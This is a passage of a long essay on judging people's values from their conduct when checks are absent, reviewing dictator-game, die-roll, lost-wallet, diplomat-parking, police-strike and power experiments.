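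Prudence is a more general problem for judging values from conduct. Suppose that half of all indifferent people work out early in life that honesty serves their interests under the usual checks, and from then on refrain as often as caring people do. The other half are careless and refrain 95 per cent of the time. A long clean record rules out the careless half but can't distinguish the prudent half from caring people. It can therefore at most double the odds that a person cares, so an observer who began 50 per cent confident of this can never get beyond 67. If nine in ten indifferent people are prudent, she can't get beyond 53.

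Observing more people under the same checks doesn't help much, because a single police force may account for the good conduct of a thousand citizens. It helps more to observe people in varied circumstances. A neighbour who has been decent when drunk, when bankrupt, when abroad and when in charge of a confused aunt's money has met different temptations under different checks, so a single calculation of self-interest is less likely to explain the good conduct in every case.

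Even complete confidence that someone cares about others is not enough to tell whether they would be safe without checks. In the bicycle model, the people with w = 0.3 and w = 0.6 both care, but only one of them is safe without them.

### Comparisons that could separate values from checks

One can look for cases in which only the checks or only the values change, rather than collecting more examples of the same conduct.

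The most direct method is to watch the same people before and after they lose a check. If F drops from 1.1 to 0, three of the five people start taking bicycles, and the change can't be due to worse people moving into the area. But a check seldom disappears without other changes. A war that drives out the police may also empty the shops, and people who loot bread may then be acting from need, like Hume's good man among ruffians. Other checks may also survive, such as the disapproval of a looter's mother who still lives in the town.

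People's conduct also depends on the penalties they expect later. Suppose the courts have closed, but everyone thinks there is an even chance that they will reopen and impose a penalty of 2.2 for anything done in the meantime. F is then still 1.1, and all five people go on behaving well. An observer who took F to be zero would credit them with values that three of them don't have. Expecting enforcement to return can also mislead an observer in the opposite direction. A man who thinks the police will be back on Monday may take on Sunday what he would otherwise have taken over a year, so people could look greedier during a weekend without police than they would during a decade without them.

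A second method compares people who are equally free of a check. If F is the same for everyone, differences in their conduct should come from differences in the people. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, did this with United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking fines until late 2002. The city still issued tickets, which recorded conduct it could not punish. Fisman and Miguel compared unpaid tickets per diplomat across 149 countries. Almost nine in ten of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so most diplomats faced similar parking conditions and temptations. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid.

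The weak point is the assumption that the diplomats were all equally free of checks. New York could not punish a diplomat, but his own government might. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this and found few. A search of 504 European news outlets produced only 25 stories about diplomats and parking in New York, and hardly any dealt with the conduct of diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who collected tickets early also did not leave their posts any sooner. Fisman and Miguel do not treat this as conclusive. They say that if diplomats did fear trouble at home, the tickets would measure how much corruption a country tolerates rather than its diplomats' personal values. People may also differ in how much they need to break the rule. Each mission had two legal parking spaces, so a mission with two or three diplomats could keep a clean record without much virtue.

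The diplomats also show how hard it is to tell whether values changed during the comparison. Their violations increased with time spent in New York, and the proportional increase was greatest among diplomats from low-corruption countries, though they started from a much lower level. Fisman and Miguel mention two possible explanations. Living without enforcement may have weakened the norms the diplomats brought from home, which in the model means that w fell. Or they may have arrived expecting some penalty and gradually learned there was none, in which case F fell and w stayed the same. Tickets would rise either way, and a researcher who counted them only at the end of a posting would mistake the diplomats' later conduct for the conduct their original values produced.

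From late 2002, New York could take the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, so the city could compare the same missions with and without a penalty. Violations fell by about 98 per cent. But they had already dropped once, after the attacks of September 2001, when the law on diplomats' parking had not changed. If the city had introduced its penalty that month, nobody could have said how much of the drop the penalty had caused.

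### Moving a check by steps, or by surprise

Weakening a check gradually gives more information than removing it at once. In the bicycle model, as F falls from 1.1 towards zero, the person with w = 0 starts to take when F drops below 1, the person with w = 0.1 when it drops below 0.8, and the person with w = 0.3 when it drops below 0.4. The level of F at which each person starts to take reveals that person's w. The people with w = 0.6 and w = 0.9 never take, so this procedure can't tell them apart. That would require a negative F, which rewards people for taking. At F = −0.5, the person with w = 0.6 takes and the person with w = 0.9 still refrains. Glaucon's just man with a reputation for villainy is in roughly this position, because he suffers so much for being just.

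To use graded changes, the researcher must know what F is for each person, and people often misjudge their chance of getting caught. A £100 fine is also a smaller penalty for a surgeon than for a student, so researchers who ignore wealth may conclude that the surgeon has worse values when she just has more money. A change in the penalty can also change how people see the act. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began to fine them for it, although in the simplest model a larger F can never increase taking. One explanation is that parents who had felt some obligation to be on time began to regard lateness as something they could buy.

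It also matters whether people know beforehand that a check will be absent. Suppose a job gives people unchecked access to other people's bicycles, has no other attraction, and costs 0.5 in training. If the employer advertises this, only the people with w = 0 and w = 0.1 will apply, because only they expect to gain more than 0.5, and so everyone in the job will be a thief. If the check had instead disappeared without warning from a workplace that all five people had already joined, three of the five would have taken something. An observer who studied only the people in the advertised job would judge people in general much more harshly than the facts support.

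In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) designed a consumer credit experiment that separates these two effects. They sent loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients of a South African lender. Some clients who applied and were approved then learned that their rate would be lower than the one in the letter. Some also learned, after signing all the paperwork, that they could keep the low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

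Clients who had answered the same kind of letter were alike on average, so if those given the surprise promise repaid more reliably, the promise was the reason. The promise acted as a check because it gave borrowers something to lose by treating the lender badly. Clients who had accepted different rates but ended up with the same terms faced the same incentives, so any difference in their repayment came from the kind of person each letter had attracted. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that incentives affected repayment and weaker evidence that the letters had attracted different kinds of people.

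When both effects are present, their design can't separate borrowers who were riskier to begin with from borrowers who accepted the loan because they already planned to make less effort. A study of checks would have the same limit, because an unsupervised job might attract people with worse values, or people with ordinary values who already plan to take advantage of the lack of supervision.

A surprise works only if people notice it and believe it. Karlan and Zinman could confirm that the lower rates were surprises, because clients were no more likely to apply if a hidden discount was waiting for them. But if a researcher secretly unplugs a shop's camera, the staff may not notice for weeks, and an employee who does notice may suspect a trap. Even one who is sure that the camera is off may keep behaving as usual for a while out of habit. In all three cases, a short study would find better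 conduct than a long one.

Experimenters can make any of these comparisons in the laboratory and assign penalties at random, but they have trouble reaching F = 0. Levitt and List point out that subjects know someone is recording and examining what they do, more closely than almost anyone does elsewhere. Levitt and List expect this scrutiny to make people look more generous than they are outside the laboratory. An experimenter can promise not to link choices to names, but subjects may doubt the promise, and they will still know that someone wants to see what people like them do.

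### Who escapes the checks

People who escape checks in ordinary life have usually done so for a reason, often one related to their values. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that someone who seizes control of the world is likely to be less moral than average, because he chose to do it. Much of what we know about unchecked power comes from people who fought for it, so it may be better evidence of their values than of the values of the people they ruled.

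People who are left unsupervised may also have been selected for their good conduct. Families give the keys to a cleaner who has never stolen anything, and a bank lets its most trusted employees into the vault alone. If such people behave well without supervision, this doesn't show that people in general would. And if one of them does steal, their earlier good conduct may have come more from prudence than from trustworthiness, because a patient thief would also avoid stealing until given the keys.

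Random assignment would remove both problems. A researcher could choose people at random, free them from every check and see what they did. Small versions of this experiment can use anonymous choices over modest sums of money. The full version would be unethical, and nobody knows how to make a person invulnerable.

### The missing observations

Nobody has ever held unlimited power. Dictators have ignored courts and newspapers, but they have all had to worry about assassins, ambitious generals and their own health. F was sometimes low for them, but it was never zero for every action they might want to take.

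This leaves a gap that better statistics can't fill. Suppose F has never fallen below 0.2 for anyone. A person with w = 0.45 would then always have refrained, since even at F = 0.2 the sum would be −0.1. At F = 0 it would be 0.1, and he would take the bicycle. Researchers could compare him with himself, with strangers and with people chosen at random, and his record would still match that of someone with w = 0.9.

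## What people do when nobody can see or punish them

No experiment can remove every check on a volunteer, but economists have become good at hiding what one volunteer does to another, and some cities have lost their police at a few hours' notice. These cases give some idea of how much worse people behave on average when a check weakens, how much more their behavior varies, and how many behave as before.

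### Ten dollars in an envelope

Many of the experiments derive from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, had pairs of students divide $10, and more than 85 per cent of the proposers offered at least $4. A refusal costs the proposer money, so it works as a punishment, and someone who offers half may be fair or may just be afraid of being refused. In the *dictator game*, the second player cannot refuse. When other researchers ran it with $10, only about 20 per cent of the dictators gave $4 or more.

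The experimenter could tell who those dictators were, even though the strangers could not. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that some dictators gave money because they didn't want to look greedy or hoped to be invited to the next experiment. So they designed a *double-blind* version, in which even the experimenter could not find out who had given what.

The experimenters put 15 people in one room and 14 in another. One of the 15 acted as monitor and gave each of the other 14, the dictators, a plain envelope. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held twenty slips and no money. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, took out ten pieces of paper in any mixture of bills and slips, and sealed the rest inside for a stranger in the other room. All the envelopes went back equally thick. Because two of them had never contained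 money, a stranger who found ten blank slips could not be sure that a dictator had kept all the money.

Hoffman and colleagues ran this experiment three times, with 36 dictators in total. Two-thirds gave nothing. Only four gave $3 or more, including two who split the money evenly and one who gave away $9, roughly a quarter of all the money given.

Most players thus gave large gifts when the other player could retaliate, few did when he couldn't, and very few did when nobody would ever know. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people share in these games mainly because they care what others think of them. They quote the ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who saw a year's worth of fox skins hanging in the open outside an Arctic cabin. Jenness explained that the skins were safe because so few people lived there that a thief had little chance of going undetected.

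Secrecy may have less effect than the envelope experiment suggests. A student who sees an experimenter go to such lengths to hide his choice could reasonably guess that she expects him to keep the money and doesn't mind. Hoffman and colleagues had already found that people respond to hints of this kind. In another version of the dictator game, the instructions presented the division as a sale and told the dictators that they had earned their role by doing well in a quiz. The experimenter could see every choice, but only 4 per cent of the dictators gave $4 and none gave $5. Telling people that they were entitled to the money reduced their gifts nearly as much as the double-blind procedure did, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

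Some people share money even when nobody can find out whether they did. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that about 40 per cent gave in an earlier experiment with complete anonymity. But when the paper's own experiment had people earn the money before deciding whether to share it, secret giving almost disappeared.

These results are at the selfish end of the literature. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study pooled more than a hundred dictator experiments with varying degrees of anonymity. On average the dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. Of the dictators, 36 per cent gave nothing, about 17 per cent gave exactly half, and 5 per cent gave everything. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. They found a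 significant effect from letting dictators take the other player's money as well as give away their own, which Engel had not.

### When the rules allow taking

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether dictators still give when they can also take money. He gave every student $5 and each dictator another $5. When the dictators could only give, 17 out of 24 gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 16 out of 46 gave something. When they could take up to $5, only 5 out of 50 gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50.

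If the first group had given money because they wanted the strangers to have it, adding an option to take money should have made no difference. List suggests that people look at the options to work out what others expect of them. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do when she can only give, but if she could have taken the stranger's money, she can give nothing and still feel fairly decent.

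In List's last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Of 47 dictators, 13 took something, 3 gave something, and 31 did neither. Most students in these experiments would take part of a stranger's windfall when the rules allowed it, but more than seven in ten left a stranger's wages alone. Most property in ordinary life is closer to wages. List followed the procedures of the older experiments, not the ones with envelopes, so his figures measure what people take with permission, which may differ from what they would take in secret.

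Taking a dollar in this game is also a much smaller offence than stealing a bicycle in the earlier model, because List's dictators gained only as much as the other player lost, while the bicycle's owner lost twice what the thief gained. With no penalty, even someone who gave other people's losses 90 per cent of the weight of his own would take the dollar, but he would not take the bicycle. Some of the dictators who took money may have cared about the other player to that degree.

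### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) gave dictators a choice in which selfishness did more damage. A dictator could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or both could have $5, so giving up $1 would give the stranger $4 more. When dictators could see these figures, 74 per cent chose the even split.

Dana, Weber and Kuang then hid the stranger's payments from another group of dictators. Half the time, at random, the payments were the same as before. The other half of the time, the stranger's payments were swapped, so the choice that paid the dictator $6 was best for both. Dictators could click a button for free to find out which game they were in. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent decided without clicking. Among dictators whose interests actually conflicted with the stranger's, the share choosing the even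 split fell to 37 per cent.

Perhaps some of them were too lazy to click, or in a hurry to finish. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with two paper folders, one showing the stranger's payments and one hiding them. Every dictator had to open one or the other, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also made the experiment double-blind. Of the dictators who saw the figures from the start, 78 per cent chose the even split, compared with only 22 per cent of those who faced the same conflict but could avoid seeing the figures. More than half opened the folder that hid the payments, and all of these took the $6. There were only 27 dictators in all, so the exact percentages do not mean much.

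Larger collections of studies find a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when people were given the information, whereas the fall in the original experiment was 37 points. Grossman and Hua collected 14 published studies in which the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and they cite others that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants. They also report that people stay ignorant less often when they have to actively choose it than when it is the default. Some, they find, are not paying attention, so not everyone who skips the information is looking for an excuse.

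Many people do seem to be, however. In the double-blind version, nobody else would know what the dictator had chosen, whichever folder he opened. He could still avoid finding out that he was being selfish by opening the uninformative one. Leaving the stranger's payments hidden is a mild form of the pill we imagined earlier, which would let a man keep the price of his eggs without feeling guilty, and many people choose it. They will give up a dollar when they can see that keeping it would harm a stranger, but they don't care enough about the stranger to find out whether it would.

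### Reporting a die that nobody else sees

Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked students in Switzerland to roll a die in private and report the number. They paid each student the reported number in francs, except that a six earned nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a fair die shows each number about a sixth of the time, so the researchers could estimate how much lying there was from how often students reported each number.

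About 17 per cent of the students must have rolled a six, but only about 6 per cent reported one. Nobody had any reason to claim a six falsely, so roughly 39 per cent of those who rolled one told the truth. Thirty-five per cent reported a five, about twice as many as could have rolled it. Too many people also reported a four, even though a liar could have earned another franc by saying five. Presumably they didn't want to look like liars, even to an experimenter who couldn't tell whether they were lying.

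*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar for each spot, honest people would average $3.50, people who always claimed a six would get $6, and the typical result would be about $4.10. Abeler and colleagues tested many possible explanations in new experiments and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Only the desire to be honest would be much protection if a person no longer cared what anyone thought of him.

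These people behaved much better than the dictators with envelopes, though they had about as much privacy and similar sums at stake. One explanation is that a dictator who keeps the $10 breaks no rule, whereas someone who misreports a die roll lies. Many people seem to have internalised a rule against lying, but few seem to have internalised one that says they must share a windfall with a stranger.

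### When nobody can punish a free rider

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed punishment but left conduct visible. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. For each token in the project, every member received 0.4 tokens. Each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. In some rounds, members could see what the others contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings.

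Even when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation, people contributed an average of 58 per cent of their tokens if others could punish them and 19 per cent if others couldn't. The gap was wider in groups that stayed together. By the last round, more than four-fifths of their members contributed everything when punishment was possible, and most contributed nothing when it wasn't.

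Contributions without punishment started at around half and fell as the rounds went by, but this doesn't show that most people are selfish once nobody can punish them. Someone who is glad to contribute as long as others do can respond to a free rider only by contributing less himself. That also hurts everyone who was contributing, and soon others cut back too. He is much like Hobbes's man who attacks out of caution, and his conduct shows as much about what he expects of the group as about what he values.

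We may learn more about values from the people who punished. In the reshuffled groups, they paid to punish strangers and could expect nothing in return. They may have acted out of anger or concern for fairness, but not for money. The check that kept the selfish members in line therefore depended on what other members cared about. If everyone had been purely selfish, nobody would have paid to punish, and the rule allowing it would have had no effect.

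### Lost wallets and unpaid tickets

Participants in all these experiments knew that somebody was studying them. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues avoided this in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at hotels, banks, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, said they had found each one in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case that held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45.

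The person at the desk wrote to the owner 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent of the time when it did. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. They were also about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it contained a key, which was useful to the owner and worthless to anyone else. This suggests some of them were thinking about the owner and not just about whether they would feel like thieves.

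A receptionist who kept a wallet still ran some risk, because the man who had handed it in might come back or a colleague might have been watching. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that cameras or the presence of other people explained the results, but they could not rule out every worry about being caught.

The differences between countries were large. Employees reported about three-quarters of the wallets in Switzerland and less than a fifth in China. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in China and found a similarly low rate of emails, but many more employees kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect than sent an email. Some of the gap therefore seems to reflect differences in how people use email.

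The diplomats in New York differed even more, although the same immunity protected them all. By Fisman and Miguel's figures, Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 unpaid parking tickets each per year, while those of around twenty countries, including Norway and Japan, had none. Nearly all of that variation disappeared once the city could take away their license plates. Someone who first studied these diplomats in 2003, after that change, could hardly have told which of them would park considerately without the threat of punishment.

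### Cities without police

On 7 October 1969, the police of Montreal went on strike over pay and stayed out for about sixteen hours. Steven Pinker, who was a teenager there and had believed that people could live peacefully without a government, describes the day in *The Blank Slate* (2002). There were six bank robberies, the first of them that morning. People looted about a hundred shops and started a dozen fires. Taxi drivers burned down the garage of a limousine company that competed with them for airport passengers. A sniper killed a provincial police officer, and a doctor killed a burglar in his own home.

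Pinker thought the strike refuted his anarchism, and it does show how quickly a city can become dangerous, but it shows much less about the average citizen. If fifty people had looted each of the hundred shops, with nobody looting twice, that would have been 5,000 people, less than half of one per cent of Montreal's population of more than a million. Many others may have been tempted to loot but stayed at home because they were afraid of the rioters. Knowing that the police would soon be back probably restrained some people and made others hurry to loot before then.

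The police strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in February 2017 lasted about three weeks. The military police, who patrol the streets there, could not legally strike, so their wives and relatives blocked the barracks gates. A police union counted roughly 200 killings, about three times the previous year's rate. The army arrived within days, but people still stayed indoors, and shops and schools closed.

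Killings are easier to count than thefts, but very few people may be responsible for them. If existing gangs used the strike to settle scores, the number of killings could triple without any ordinary citizen becoming violent. The other three or four million residents would still have been in just as much danger. People who design constitutions to guard against knaves are also concerned with the harm a few people can do.

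### How much conduct changes

How much average conduct worsens without checks depends a great deal on what people are tempted to do, because they have stronger scruples about some kinds of wrongdoing than about others. The diplomats' parking violations fell by 98 per cent once the city could penalise them, so they had been about fifty times as common before. People who rolled a die that nobody else could see took only about a quarter of the money they could have gained by lying. The diplomats might well have behaved better with the die than they did when parking.

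As checks weaken, the differences between people's conduct can widen and then narrow again. In the ultimatum game, most proposers offered close to half. In an ordinary dictator game, gifts ranged from nothing to half and sometimes more. In the double-blind game, most dictators gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups ended up bunched at full contribution with punishment and near zero without it. Conduct varied little when the check was strong enough to restrain almost everyone, or when the temptation was strong enough to sway almost everyone. It varied most in between, where a modest difference in values could change the decision.

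Even without checks, two people who behave identically may have quite different values. Suppose one dictator would give away a dollar if it were worth two dollars to the stranger, and another would do so only if it were worth twenty. In the envelope game it is worth only one dollar to the stranger, so both dictators keep it.

The share of people who stay decent in secret varies from study to study. Only 11 per cent of the dictators gave $3 or more in secret, but about 39 per cent of the Swiss students told the truth about a die when it cost them money. Employees reported about half of the wallets that had money in them, and 72 per cent of List's dictators left a stranger's wages alone. These results suggest that when nobody is watching, most people will leave alone what plainly belongs to somebody else, but far fewer will make a stranger better off at their own expense. Someone who only wants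 to be left in peace therefore has more reason for comfort than someone who depends on other people's gifts.

### Larger temptations and older habits

A sceptic could reply that these sums are too small to matter, since people who turn down a few dollars to keep a good opinion of themselves might accept a few million. List's results give this some support, because almost twice as many dictators took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. In his account, people weigh the money against their moral reluctance to be selfish, and $5 outweighed that reluctance for more of his dictators than $1 did.

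Other experiments have found that raising the stakes has little effect over the range that researchers can afford. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, people did not lie noticeably more when the amount they could gain rose from a few cents to $50. Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2019) reviewed dictator games with different stakes and found that people gave a slightly smaller share when there was more money to divide. In the wallet experiment, however, employees were most likely to report the wallets with the most money.

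Part of the explanation may be that the victim's loss grew along with the temptation, both with the wallets and in the dictator games. If someone gives a fixed weight to other people's losses and faces no penalty, multiplying both the gain and the loss by ten does not change what he will do. It matters a lot when there is a penalty, because a fine that deters a man from stealing one bicycle may not deter him from stealing a lorry full of them. So larger stakes can make a check ineffective while leaving this kind of concern for others as effective as before.

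Secrecy may also matter more as the stakes rise. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy (2017) found that people who reported a die roll lied no more often for larger rewards. But when participants instead thought of a number, rolled the die and said whether the two matched, more of them lied as the reward grew. Nobody else could know what number they had thought of, so they could be certain that a lie would not be discovered. In other experiments, fear of exposure may partly explain why larger rewards did not seem to increase lying.

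Taxes involve much larger sums than laboratory experiments can offer. The United States Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014 to 2016 taxpayers failed to report about 1 per cent of wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from. For income that nobody else reports, such as a small business's takings, the figure was about 55 per cent. Some of this was honest error, and people who want to hide income may choose work that lets them do so. But so large a difference is hard to attribute to bad bookkeeping, and people who hide income do so despite the risk of an audit and a penalty.

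Good conduct in a short experiment might also just be habit. A student who has lived for twenty years among police and neighbours would probably keep behaving as usual for half an hour in a laboratory. The evidence on this is mixed. Abeler and colleagues found that people who reported many rolls of a die lied roughly as much at the end as at the beginning. But contributions in Fehr and Gächter's groups collapsed within ten rounds, and the diplomats broke more rules the longer they stayed in New York.

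A much longer interruption began in Denmark in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the Danish police. The Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes describes the effects in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966). Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to about a hundred, but fraud and embezzlement hardly seem to have increased. An embezzler's employer usually knows his name and can still report him when the police return, whereas someone who robs a stranger may never be identified. The Danes were without their regular police for more than seven months, and for most of that time they had good reason to expect the war to end soon.

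## What people do when others cannot resist them

How people treat those at their mercy is some of the best evidence of how their values would lead them to act without checks, though powerful people usually still have to reckon with one another. Even after Copenhagen lost its police, a shopkeeper could bolt his door, and a robber could run into someone stronger than himself. But some victims can't hit back or leave, and whoever controls them can take what he wants by force, as human beings could from the weaker creatures Hume imagined.

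### Students in charge of other students

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students manage workers they could not see. Half the managers could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, and the rest could only persuade. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so neither group had better workers.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) compared managers who had formal powers with managers who could only persuade. Those with formal powers relied on persuasion in only 16 per cent of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. That is not very damning, since a pay rise also counted as a use of power. But they also rated their workers lower than the other managers did, and were less likely to credit a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Only 35 per cent wanted to meet the worker for coffee,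 compared with 79 per cent of the other managers.

MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's study and wrote to specialists in the field, but found none. In his own pilot study, managers with formal powers used them in one of 16 attempts. The pilot is too small to refute Kipnis, whose sample of 28 business students is itself weak evidence for a general claim about power.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly made 162 Swiss students leaders of either one or three anonymous followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. The leaders controlled real money. By default, a leader earned slightly more than a follower. The leader could keep this division, give up 10 points to help the followers, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points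 and took 180 from the followers. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the two options that increased the leader's earnings but reduced the group's total.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Followers were equally helpless in all four groups, so these differences come from how many people the leader controlled and how much there was to take. The leaders need not have become worse people as their power grew. With three followers, the 60-point loss came to only 20 points each, and a leader might mind that less than taking all 60 from one person. If so, a ruler with millions of subjects would find it hard to notice the harm he does, because he can become very rich by taking a little from each of them.

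The fourth option tripled the stakes, which can also change a decision without changing anyone's values. For example, a leader might give her followers' losses half the weight of her own and feel 40 points' worth of discomfort about any selfish choice. The smaller selfish option is worth 50 − 30 − 40 = −20 to her, so she refuses it. The larger one is worth 150 − 90 − 40 = 20, so she takes it. Bendahan and colleagues favour a different explanation, that power reduces the discomfort itself, but the results of this experiment are consistent with both.

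In a second experiment, before telling anyone who would lead, the researchers asked students what a responsible leader would do. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent chose the generous option, and 3 per cent chose the selfish one. Everyone heard these results. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. All of them began with one follower and three options, but a randomly chosen 72 got two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

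Most of these leaders broke a rule they had just endorsed. Among those who had not recommended the selfish option, 47 per cent of the leaders with less power never made a selfish choice in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of the leaders with more power. Selfishness rose only when leaders got more power. The leaders with less power behaved much the same throughout, so 15 rounds of controlling a helpless stranger did not make them greedier.

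Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty began with fewer selfish choices, but having more power still made them more selfish. This may be because people answer such questionnaires by thinking about their ordinary lives, in which most of the usual checks are present. The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva and found that selfishness grew most among powerful leaders with high levels of it.

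In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two kinds of power and found that extra options directly increased self-interested behaviour, while extra followers did so only indirectly. What a leader can gain seems to matter more than how many people are under him.

### Power in different hands

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) thought that the effect of power might depend on what a person associates with it. They selected students who tend to keep track of what others owe them and students who pay more attention to what others need. They seated each student in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, and asked the student to divide some tasks with another participant who had not arrived. In the professor's chair, the students who kept track of what they were owed left more of the work to the other person, while those who paid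 attention to others' needs took on more of it themselves.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a similar split. They asked 102 undergraduates how important it was to their sense of themselves to be caring, fair, generous and so on, a measure they call moral identity. Some students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

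Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* reports that students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. This fits the observation in *Social power* (Brauer and Bourhis, 2006) that powerful people act more often than others and also behave more variably.

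An essay doesn't give anyone power, however. All the students could take the same points from the same pool, at the same risk. If the essay affected them, it did so by changing how they felt or what they noticed. DeCelles and colleagues think it made some students more aware of the moral side of the choice and others less. The experiment didn't test what people do when a check is actually removed.

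### Findings that failed to replicate

Psychologists have used such essays to create a feeling of power in many experiments, but the results have not held up well. In one of the best known, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to draw a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who had written about having power drew it to read correctly from their own point of view, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about being in someone else's power. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things as others do.

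FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists a failed replication by Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the same experiment in person and with online samples from the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

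Other researchers asked whether people who feel powerful worry less about their reputation, which would weaken reputation as a check on them. In the first two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, neither the essay task nor a word-based alternative made people feel noticeably more powerful or changed their concern for their reputation. Lammers et al. defend the essay task by arguing that its effect depends on how easily people can recall an occasion when they had power. That may explain some of the failures, but it also means that researchers can't assume the task has worked.

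In 2009, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported that having influence over others and being free of others' influence both make people readier to act but have opposite effects on stereotyping. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019), which had 295 participants instead of 113, found no support for the claim about readiness to act and partial support for the one about stereotyping. Stapel later admitted to inventing data for many of his papers. That is a reason for caution with his work from that period, though it doesn't show that anything was wrong with the 2009 study.

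Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Temporarily making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, whichever technique the researchers used. The effect depended on how visible the helping was, so reputation may still matter to people who feel powerful.

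The Stanford prison experiment is more famous than any of these studies, but it is weaker evidence. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo made some students guards over others in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Zimbardo's team had encouraged the guards to be tough. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that who took part also mattered. The newspaper advertisement had sought volunteers for a study of prison life. When Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) placed advertisements with and without those words, those that mentioned prison life attracted people who scored higher on aggressiveness and lower on empathy.

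Bendahan and colleagues let leaders actually decide what other people earned, rather than just making them feel powerful. The results deserve more weight because of this, although the participants were business students playing for tens of dollars at most.

### Whether power reveals values or changes them

A man who has been polite to his colleagues for ten years is promoted, and within a month he is shouting at them. Perhaps he always wanted to shout and is now free to, or perhaps having authority over his colleagues has made him care less about them. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) reviews research on both possibilities. Power may free people to act as they already wished, and it may also make them feel entitled to more than before.

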